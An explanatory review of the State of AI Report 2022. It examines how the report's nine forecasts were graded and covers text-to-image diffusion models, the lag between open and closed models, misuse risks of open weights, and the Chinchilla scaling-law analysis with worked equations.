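# The State of AI Report 2022: diffusion models, Chinchilla and US chip export controls

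## What the report is and how its forecasts fared

The *State of AI Report 2022* is a 114-page slide deck about twelve months of work in artificial intelligence. Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, published it on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was the fifth edition of a free annual series, and the index on Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* site lists editions from June 2018 to October 2026. It covered topics including the spread of image generators, a new view of how much text a language model needs, open copies of closed models, US limits on chip sales to China, and the size of the AI safety field.

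Benaich and Hogarth called the deck "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen". Most slides summarize other people's work, such as research papers, company announcements and investment totals from the start-up database Dealroom. Benaich and Hogarth also produced some counts themselves. To gauge chip designer NVIDIA's lead, for instance, they counted the AI papers that mention each kind of chip, and found that graphics chips appeared in 78 times as many papers as Google's rival design. The series' website now carries a caution that such a count shows which chips researchers relied on, not how many were shipped or installed.

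There are five chapters: Research, Industry, Politics, Safety and Predictions. Safety had a chapter to itself for the first time.

### Authors and interests

Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and life science companies, and has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and later Plural, an investment platform for European start-ups. Two doctoral students, Othmane Sebbouh in Paris and Nitarshan Rajkumar in Cambridge, worked as research assistants. In their launch post, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth thank Rajkumar particularly for help with AI safety. Six outsiders reviewed the deck, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

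Benaich and Hogarth both have money in companies they write about, which they disclose near the end of the deck. Hogarth lists personal investments in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and in Helsing, a European defence company. Benaich links to Air Street's portfolio. The State of AI Report's *About the State of AI* page calls the series independent, in contrast to reports sponsored by vendors, but a report without sponsors can still cover companies its writers have invested in. The 2022 deck revisited six old forecasts and upgraded one because Helsing had raised $100 million, and another because Anthropic had set itself up as a public benefit corporation. The facts were public and nothing suggests bad faith, but Hogarth was helping to grade forecasts that depended on companies in which he held shares.

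### The basic terms

The deck assumes some knowledge of machine learning. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its data well. A model's size is its number of parameters. Language models train on text, which developers split into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Training runs on *GPUs*, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built them for computer graphics and have adapted them to AI since 2012. A model has *open weights* if its developer releases its parameters (also called weights) so that others can run and change it.

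Parameters, tokens and compute hang together, as a later model shows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives all three numbers for the largest Llama 3 model from Meta, the owner of Facebook: 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Divide the operations by the product of the other two:

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{(4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13})} \approx 6$$

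Training on each token takes about six operations per parameter, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text.

### The nine forecasts

The deck's last chapter contains nine forecasts for the following twelve months. Benaich (2023) graded them a year later in *State of AI Report*. He was the sole author because Hogarth had left and was leading the British government's AI safety taskforce. Several of the forecasts mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future machines that could match and then exceed people at all economically valuable mental work.

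| Forecast, October 2022 | Grade, October 2023 | Evidence that Benaich gave |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind trains a 10-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on several kinds of data, about ten times the size of its Gato | Miss | No public research of this kind |
| NVIDIA announces a strategic relationship with an AGI-focused organisation | Partial | Investments in several, among them Cohere, Inflection and Adept |
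| A leading language model learns from ten times Chinchilla's data, "proving" the value of more data over more parameters | Hit | A reported 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4, against 1.4 trillion |
| Generative audio tools attract over 100,000 developers by September 2023 | Hit | ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai each claim over a million users |
| Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft invests over $1 billion in an AGI or open source AI company | Hit | Microsoft's further $10 billion for OpenAI |
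| A high-profile AI chip start-up closes, or sells for under half its last valuation | Miss | Lower valuations, but no major closure or cheap sale |
| An elected British, American or EU politician backs regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs | Miss | More calls for regulation, none on this model |
| Investors put over $100 million into dedicated AI alignment organisations | Hit | Anthropic's "up to $4B" in September 2023 |
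| A major site of user-generated content (such as Reddit) agrees a commercial settlement with an AI start-up (such as OpenAI) over training data | Hit | OpenAI's six-year licence from Shutterstock |

Perrigo (2023) reported this result in TIME, in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, writing that five of the nine forecasts had turned out to be accurate. Microsoft's investment clearly meets its forecast. The audio forecast was graded more loosely, because Benaich and Hogarth had made a prediction about developers and the evidence concerns users, many of whom may not be developers. The other three forecasts counted as accurate need closer examination.

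### Ten times Chinchilla's data

Chinchilla, a language model from Google's laboratory DeepMind, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so meeting the forecast required 14 trillion. The 13 trillion that Benaich cited for GPT-4 falls short, at 9.3 times Chinchilla's figure.

The number is also uncertain, because OpenAI published neither the size of GPT-4 nor the make-up of its training data. The estimate comes from Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, and they wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources". Benaich acknowledged the uncertainty by writing "We don't know for sure" beside the grade. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), OpenAI used about two trillion further tokens to adapt the model to images. Counting them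 would bring the total to 15 trillion, enough to meet the forecast, but Benaich did not include them.

The second half of the forecast was that the new model would show that data matters more than parameters. GPT-4 did not show this, if the leaked figures are right. It has about 1.8 trillion parameters, some 26 times Chinchilla's 70 billion, so size grew faster than data did. GPT-4 reportedly uses only two of its sixteen sub-networks for any given token, but at about 111 billion parameters each, those two together are still three times the size of Chinchilla.

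Meta's largest Llama 3 model provided a clearer example in July 2024, nine months after the grading. It was trained on 11 times as many tokens as Chinchilla but had fewer than six times the parameters. Benaich and Hogarth predicted the right direction but expected the change too soon. Under the rules the series now publishes, "a threshold that was approached but not crossed" earns a partial grade, which seems right here given the evidence Benaich used.

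### Anthropic as an alignment organisation

Alignment is research into making AI systems do what people intend, and whether this forecast came true depends on how "dedicated" is read. Anthropic does a great deal of alignment research, and three slides in the 2022 safety chapter draw on it, but the company also builds and sells large models. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* gives the purpose of the wider collaboration as developing "the most reliable and high-performing foundation models in the industry", alongside its safety research. Amazon's motive was commercial too. Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) describes the deal as part of Amazon's effort to become a major player in generative AI, whereas Benaich and Hogarth had expected growing awareness of the risks to prompt the investment.

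The State of AI Report 2022 is inconsistent about whether Anthropic is a safety company. A footnote to a funding chart counts Anthropic's fundraising under safety. Seven slides later, the report calls Conjecture, a small London company, the first well-funded start-up "purely focusing on AGI alignment", which would be wrong if Anthropic already was one. The previous year's report had forecast that Anthropic would become a third pole of AGI research, alongside OpenAI and DeepMind.

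The series' editors have since changed their evidence to the $450 million that Anthropic raised in May 2023, which they cite in the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. That is a sum received, whereas the earlier "up to $4 billion" was a ceiling, but it is still unclear whether Anthropic qualifies as a "dedicated" alignment organisation. If a commercial developer with a large safety programme counts, Anthropic raised several times the forecast amount. But "dedicated" would ordinarily mean devoted to alignment, and the editors have yet to name an organisation of that kind that raised the money.

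### Shutterstock as a user-generated content site

Shutterstock licenses photographs, video and music. The best argument for the grade is that outside contributors supply this material. But they upload it to sell, whereas Reddit users post to talk to one another. Shutterstock calls itself a platform for licensing and a content marketplace, so granting OpenAI a licence was part of its ordinary business, while a similar deal would have been new for Reddit.

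A bigger problem is that OpenAI was already paying Shutterstock for training data when Benaich and Hogarth predicted that an AI start-up would make such a deal. Shutterstock (2023) announced the six-year agreement in July 2023 as a "renewal and significant expansion" of an existing partnership. In October 2022, the month of the forecast, Shutterstock had said that the partnership began in 2021 and quoted OpenAI as saying that data licensed from Shutterstock was "critical to the training of DALL-E", OpenAI's image generator.

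The deal they had in mind came on 16 May 2024, seven months after the grading, when OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to Reddit's stream of posts (OpenAI, 2024). The series' current definition of a partial includes "the right trend through the wrong actor", which fits Shutterstock very well.

If the data and Shutterstock forecasts are graded as partial hits, the 2022 list has three hits, three partial hits and three misses. Counting each partial hit as half a hit gives a score of 50%, compared with the official 61%. Grading the alignment forecast as a miss as well would lower the score from 50% to 39%.

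### The record since 2018

The State of AI Report's audit of its own forecasts covers 69 that have come due, from the 2018 to 2025 editions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% on hits alone or 57% with half credit for partials. The 2022 list, as officially graded, scored slightly above average. In an earlier breakdown of 59 forecasts, those about products and company behaviour scored highest, at 75% with half credit, while those about geopolitics and investment scored 38%. The editors attribute most of their misses to timing, and the Llama 3 and Reddit cases support this explanation.

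The report's editors acknowledge that they grade their own forecasts, and they advise readers to treat those marked partly correct with suspicion. The hits deserve some suspicion too. In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth forecast that a small hybrid model would match the best score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with a tenth of the parameters. Google's MaxViT then scored 89.53% against the record of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. It met neither condition, but the State of AI Report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, still counts the forecast as a hit. The editors also say that they never edit a forecast after publication, but according to a note on the scorecard, a 2023 forecast about a large AI company acquiring a chip firm was later changed to "acquires or builds", and it is also marked as a hit.

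Other grades are strict. The State of AI Report 2022 reopened six old forecasts, and the scorecard still lists five as misses because the events came after the deadline or never fully happened. The scorecard gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can check the grades.

They defend the overall rate by arguing that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of the forecasts concern events that seldom happen in any given year, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a particular sum changing hands. They add that a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen "would score well and say nothing". This is a fair point about many items on the list, since being right half the time about events with a one-in-ten chance would be remarkable.

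That defence fits other forecasts badly. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI when Benaich and Hogarth forecast an investment of that kind, and their own deck mentions it. Some of the hits are forecasts that little would change: that self-driving cars would stay largely in research (2019), that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments (2023), and that NVIDIA's challengers would make no dent (2024). A bigger problem for the defence is that the authors attach no probabilities to their forecasts. Readers cannot tell which ones they thought likely and which they thought were long shots, so they cannot work out how much better than chance a 48% hit rate is.

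## Text-to-image diffusion and the open copies of closed models

Four slides in the research chapter cover programs that generate images or video from a written description. Benaich and Hogarth call diffusion models the "undisputable" state of the art for still images. A year earlier they had reported only that diffusion was overtaking an older method, generative adversarial networks (GANs), on a few benchmarks. Between the two reports, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Google followed with Imagen soon afterwards, and Stability AI introduced Stable Diffusion in August. Stability AI was a start-up that, like its rival Midjourney, had been almost unknown. Benaich and Hogarth also saw diffusion spreading to video, audio, text and molecular design, and it did spread. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, proteins,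 new materials and weather forecasting among the successful uses of diffusion models.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image remains. Training it requires noisy images whose originals are known, which developers can easily make by adding noise to real images.

Write an image as a list of numbers $x_0$, one for each colour at each pixel. Noising proceeds in $T$ steps, often 1,000. At step $t$ a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the variance carries over and fresh Gaussian noise supplies the rest. Sums of Gaussian noise are Gaussian too, so a single formula gives the result of any number of steps:

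$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$$

Early on, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the picture looks slightly grainy. When $\bar\alpha_t$ falls to 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus 0.87 times the noise. By the last step, almost none of the image is left.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ to look at the noisy image and the step number and estimate the noise. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average squared error of that estimate:

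$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\;\right]$$

Each round of training picks an image, a step and some noise at random, combines them using the first formula, and adjusts the network's parameters to improve its next estimate slightly.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, since the first formula can be solved for $x_0$. So why not do the whole job in one go? The trouble is that squared error favours the average of all plausible answers. When the input is nearly pure noise, a huge range of images is plausible, and their average is a blur. The sampler therefore removes a little noise, runs the network again on the result, and repeats. Starting from pure noise $x_T$, it computes

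$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $z$ is a small dose of fresh noise, which the sampler leaves out at the last step. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) contains a proof that this amounts to guessing the clean image first and then drawing a slightly less noisy version of $x_t$ that is consistent with the guess.

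Slide 30 gets the idea right, but Benaich and Hogarth write that a neural network sets both the mean and the covariance of each denoising step. In the original method, the network sets only the mean, and the noise schedule determines the amount of fresh noise, $\sigma_t$. Some later models learn both. The slide also correctly describes the procedure as slow, because a diffusion model runs its network at every step, while a GAN runs its network once per image.

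### Guidance by a caption

To make the image fit a caption $c$, developers feed the caption to the network as well, so that it computes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. Images made this way often follow the text only loosely. The standard remedy is *classifier-free guidance*. During training, developers blank out the caption for a share of the examples, so the same network learns to denoise with and without one. At each sampling step they run it both ways and exaggerate the difference:

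$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty caption and $s$ is the guidance scale. With $s = 0$ the caption has no effect, and with $s = 1$ the result is the ordinary captioned estimate. Larger values push the image further towards the features that distinguish pictures with this caption from pictures in general.

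A high guidance setting reduces variety. Twenty requests for a dog produce twenty clear but rather similar dogs, and at a very high setting the colours turn garish. Benaich and Hogarth describe this as trading diversity for fidelity. They don't mention that guidance also roughly doubles the computing at every step, because the network has to run twice.

### DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Parti

DALL-E 2 depends on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI system that converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how DALL-E 2 generates an image. A model called the prior turns the caption into the embedding of an image that would suit it. A diffusion model called the decoder then generates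 a small picture to match that embedding, and further diffusion models enlarge it.

An embedding captures the subject and style of a picture but few of its details, so the decoder can produce many different pictures from the same one. Ramesh and colleagues found that generating an embedding first increased variety with little loss of realism, which eases the trade-off that guidance creates between the two. But an embedding doesn't reliably capture which property belongs to which object, and DALL-E 2 tended to confuse a red cube on a blue one with a blue cube on a red one.

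Stable Diffusion saves work by denoising something smaller than the image. It follows Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, who first train an autoencoder: one network that compresses an image and another that restores it. All the denoising then happens in the compressed version, or *latent*. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colours,

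$$512 \times 512 \times 3 = 786{,}432 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 64 \times 64 \times 4 = 16{,}384$$

The diffusion network handles 48 times fewer numbers at every step, and the restoring network runs only once, at the end. Computing time doesn't fall by the same factor, because it depends on the network's design, but it falls enough for Stable Diffusion to run on a good home graphics card. The diffusion network takes in the caption through *cross-attention* layers, in which each part of the image draws on the words most relevant to it. The autoencoder discards some detail and has to make it up when restoring the image, so small lettering and distant faces suffer most.

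Google's Parti uses an *autoregressive* approach instead of diffusion. It treats a picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model does with text. Benaich and Hogarth show pictures from versions with 350 million and 20 billion parameters, and note that the larger one had learned to spell words inside an image. This seems at odds with the word "undisputable" on their previous slide. They give no scores that would settle which approach was better, and in the heading they call the comparison a battle that "rages".

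Four years later, it is not publicly known which approach the leading image generator uses. As of 29 November, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst ranked first for art among the 88 models that Arena (2026) ranks by users' votes, and OpenAI also holds the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched the preceding generation, it declined to tell reporters whether the model used diffusion, autoregression or a mixture. But OpenAI called that model a "GPT for images", and it had described the generator built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive. The leading generators may well use Parti's autoregressive approach, which the deck treats as the exception.

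### How long the closed models stayed closed

On slides 34 to 36, Benaich and Hogarth claim that outsiders had copied or improved on landmark models from OpenAI and DeepMind "much faster than we'd have expected". They list how long each model stayed closed: 14 months for GPT-3, 15 for DALL-E and 35 for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. They do not say which releases begin and end each period, but the dates on the slides fit only a few releases.

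| Closed model | Months "closed" | Open release that fits | A closer or later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 14 | GPT-J, dated August 2021 | OPT-175B after 23 months, BLOOM after 25 |
| DALL-E, January 2021 | 15 | DALL-E mini, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 4 months after DALL-E 2 |
| AlphaFold 1, August 2018 | 35 | AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | None needed, but DeepMind opened AlphaFold 2 itself |

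The GPT-3 figure is the weakest. EleutherAI, a research collective that builds models outside universities and large companies, in fact released GPT-J in June 2021, which would shorten the gap to a year. But GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, 29 times as many. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, but a difference this large makes GPT-J more an open model of the same type than a copy. EleutherAI's next model, GPT-NeoX, had 20 billion parameters, still only about a ninth of GPT-3's count.

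Open models of GPT-3's size appeared about two years after GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, but gave the full version only to researchers who applied for it. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, followed in July from BigScience, a large collaboration led by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Anyone could download BLOOM, so 25 months is the fairest estimate of how long a model like GPT-3 stayed closed.

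The DALL-E figure has the same flaw. DALL-E mini was a much smaller volunteer project, and it appeared the same month OpenAI moved on to DALL-E 2. But the deck also includes better evidence for its argument than the number in the title, because Stable Diffusion came out four months after DALL-E 2 and rivalled it.

The phrase "community-driven" fits AlphaFold poorly because DeepMind itself published the code of AlphaFold 2, in the same month that a university laboratory in Seattle released its competitor, RoseTTAFold. Benaich and Hogarth add a caveat in small print that the models are "not necessarily replicas, but can be improved versions or independently developed". The caveat appears only on the AlphaFold slide, though it is more necessary on the GPT-3 slide.

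### Who paid for Stable Diffusion

In the politics chapter, Benaich and Hogarth explain why these copies mattered to them. Over a decade, the computing power used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold, while academics' share of those experiments had fallen from about 60% to almost nothing. The task force that the US government set up in 2021 to plan a shared national computing resource was not due to deliver its final report until December 2022. In the meantime, EleutherAI had published a large text dataset, the Pile, and three generations of language models. Benaich and Hogarth concluded that the collectives were taking over from academia.

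The report's main example is Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had obtained 4,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs and lent computing power to groups that had previously relied on occasional donations. These included LAION, which assembled a dataset of 5 billion image-caption pairs, and CompVis, the group behind latent diffusion. Stability also funded doctoral students and hired core members of EleutherAI. It released Stable Diffusion's weights and sold access through a service called DreamStudio to recover some of its spending.

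Benaich and Hogarth put the cost of training at under $600,000, a small sum for a model that rivalled OpenAI's. At a rental price of $4 an hour per GPU, $600,000 buys 150,000 GPU-hours, which Stability's full cluster could supply in a day and a half. But that sum would not have been enough to create the model, because it excludes the cluster, the dataset, and the years of research and failed runs before the final one.

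Academia had not really dropped out either. CompVis was a university group, and its paper presents the latent method as a way to train on limited computing resources, the shortage the deck describes. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The deck itself names GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, as the year's most notable large academic project. Universities still supplied ideas and people but lacked hardware on a company's scale. Benaich and Hogarth now make a similar point on the series' website, where they say that researchers could share models and code, but access to chips and money still shaped who could run leading experiments.

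### Misuse after release

None of the slides on open releases mentions misuse, which is odd because Benaich and Hogarth warn elsewhere in the deck that a drug-discovery model can be used to design nerve agents. They do raise safety when they discuss the compute gap, but as an argument for wider access, because few outsiders can study the dangers of large models if only a few companies can build them. This is a good argument, since many kinds of safety research need access to the weights.

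Publishing a model cannot be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, ban users, fix faults for everyone at once, and withdraw the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes protections of this kind, with safeguards added as new risks appear, and OpenAI announced that it would retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026. Stability can do none of this to copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers. Their owners can delete the safety filter, or train the model further on photographs of a particular person to make fake pictures of them, and nobody else sees the requests. Benaich and Hogarth argue, in discussing chatbots, that companies can fix safety problems only by making their systems widely available. That holds for hosted systems, but a fix to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it.

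By 2026 there was direct evidence of how attackers could misuse a strong open-weight model. Ament, Edelman and colleagues, whose October report appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, studied the period after a Firefox security fix is published but before it reaches users, when the fix reveals the flaw and most browsers are still vulnerable. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Its developer, Z.ai, is part of the line of work that produced Tsinghua's GLM-130B, which the 2022 deck singled out for praise.

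### The gap in 2026

How much danger open weights add depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open model to the day the open model's weights were released. Several major open models were between two and six months behind at release. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

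Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag is $5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4$ months.

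Averages of this kind probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months on tests of cyberattack and defence skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data. All these figures compare released models, and a closed laboratory may have had a better one in private for some time.

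Arena reports that the best open image model, Qwen-Image-2.1, has 86% of the leader's rating for art. This percentage understates the difference, because a gap of about 200 points on this type of rating scale means the open model would win only about one direct comparison in four.

Even so, a lag of a few months is far shorter than the two years it took to produce an open model of GPT-3's size, though the first lag is measured by test scores and the second by model size. Benaich and Hogarth were right that open models would keep up, but less right about who would make them. The open models in Raschka's comparison come from companies such as Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon, and none from a research collective. The companies also share less about their training data. EleutherAI and LAION published their datasets, but Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined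 came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

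## Chinchilla: dividing a training budget between model size and data

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, which DeepMind introduced a year and a half later, has 280 billion. Their developers trained each on 300 billion tokens. On slide 26, Benaich and Hogarth report DeepMind's conclusion that language models of this kind were "significantly undertrained", meaning trained on too little text for their size. DeepMind supported this conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and got better results.

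The slide reports the finding correctly but gives Gopher 230 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, the correct number shown on slide 34. The error is confusing because the argument depends on the two models using the same amount of training compute, and a Gopher with 230 billion parameters would have needed about 30% less than Chinchilla.

### Two answers to one question

Since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the compute $C$, the number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ are related by

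$$C \approx 6ND$$

A developer often knows $C$ in advance, from the number of chips and the weeks available. Choosing $N$ then fixes $D$. In this line of research, the best $N$ is the one that gives the lowest *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. For each token in the text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that as training compute $C$ grows, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text only as $C^{0.27}$. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this rule. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, Gopher on 1.1,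 and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, on 0.5.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that as compute increases, model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion. Ten times the compute then means about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, and the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. By this standard, a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

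### Three ways of finding the optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, the longest 16 times the shortest, and recorded the loss throughout. For any amount of compute, they could then look up which model had the lowest loss. The best size grew as $C^{0.50}$.
- **Fixed budgets.** They set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the larger models less text so that the total stayed the same. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest get too little text. The bottoms of the valleys moved as $C^{0.49}$.
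- **A formula.** They fitted an equation for the loss to the final results of all these runs. Its optimum grew as $C^{0.46}$.

For Gopher's compute, these estimates put the best model size at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion, partly because a larger model trained with the same compute needs less text.

The formula is worth working through, since later researchers have relied on it and found errors in it:

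$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training text.

To find the best split, replace $D$ with $C/6N$:

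$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger $N$ shrinks the size penalty and raises the text penalty. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which happens when

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more text. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

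If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both powers are one half and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. Kaplan's advice would be right only if $\beta$ were almost three times $\alpha$.

### Gopher and Chinchilla compared

The two models cost about the same to train:

$$\text{Gopher: } 6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 5.0 \times 10^{23}$$

$$\text{Chinchilla: } 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) = 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

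DeepMind's own counts for Gopher, which don't rely on this shortcut, are between 5.8 and 6.3 × 10²³. The formula then predicts these losses:

$$\text{Gopher: } 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 \approx 1.99$$

$$\text{Chinchilla: } 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Gopher's shortage of text increases its loss nearly five times as much as its limited size does. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.03 to the loss, but its extra text lowers it by 0.09. The net improvement looks tiny, raising the typical (geometric average) probability given to the correct next token from 13.6% to 14.4%.

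The difference was much clearer on tests of ability. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on just four. According to the slide, Chinchilla also beat "other large models" on BIG-bench, but DeepMind compared it only with Gopher there. Gains were small on some tests of common sense. Chinchilla scored 80.8% against Gopher's 79.2% on HellaSwag, and the two tied on PIQA.

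Some of the improvement may come from changes other than the better split. DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these changes helped on their own. For a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale, DeepMind trained two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, the size that Kaplan's rule recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to DeepMind's own recommendation. The smaller model had the lower loss.

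### Errors in the fitted formula

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods imply 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. They recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the same equation.

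They found two errors. DeepMind had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, and because $D$ is so large, the rounding inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the lead researchers at DeepMind confirmed this. The early stop also explains why DeepMind's margins of error were so small that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

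The effect is easy to see by applying each set of constants to Chinchilla's compute, 5.9 × 10²³ operations:

| Constants | Predicted loss, Gopher | Predicted loss, Chinchilla | Best model for this compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed, rounded | 1.99 | 1.94 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 93 |
| With more digits, from the paper's source file | 1.97 | 1.92 | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 59 |
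| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.00 | 1.97 | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 18 |

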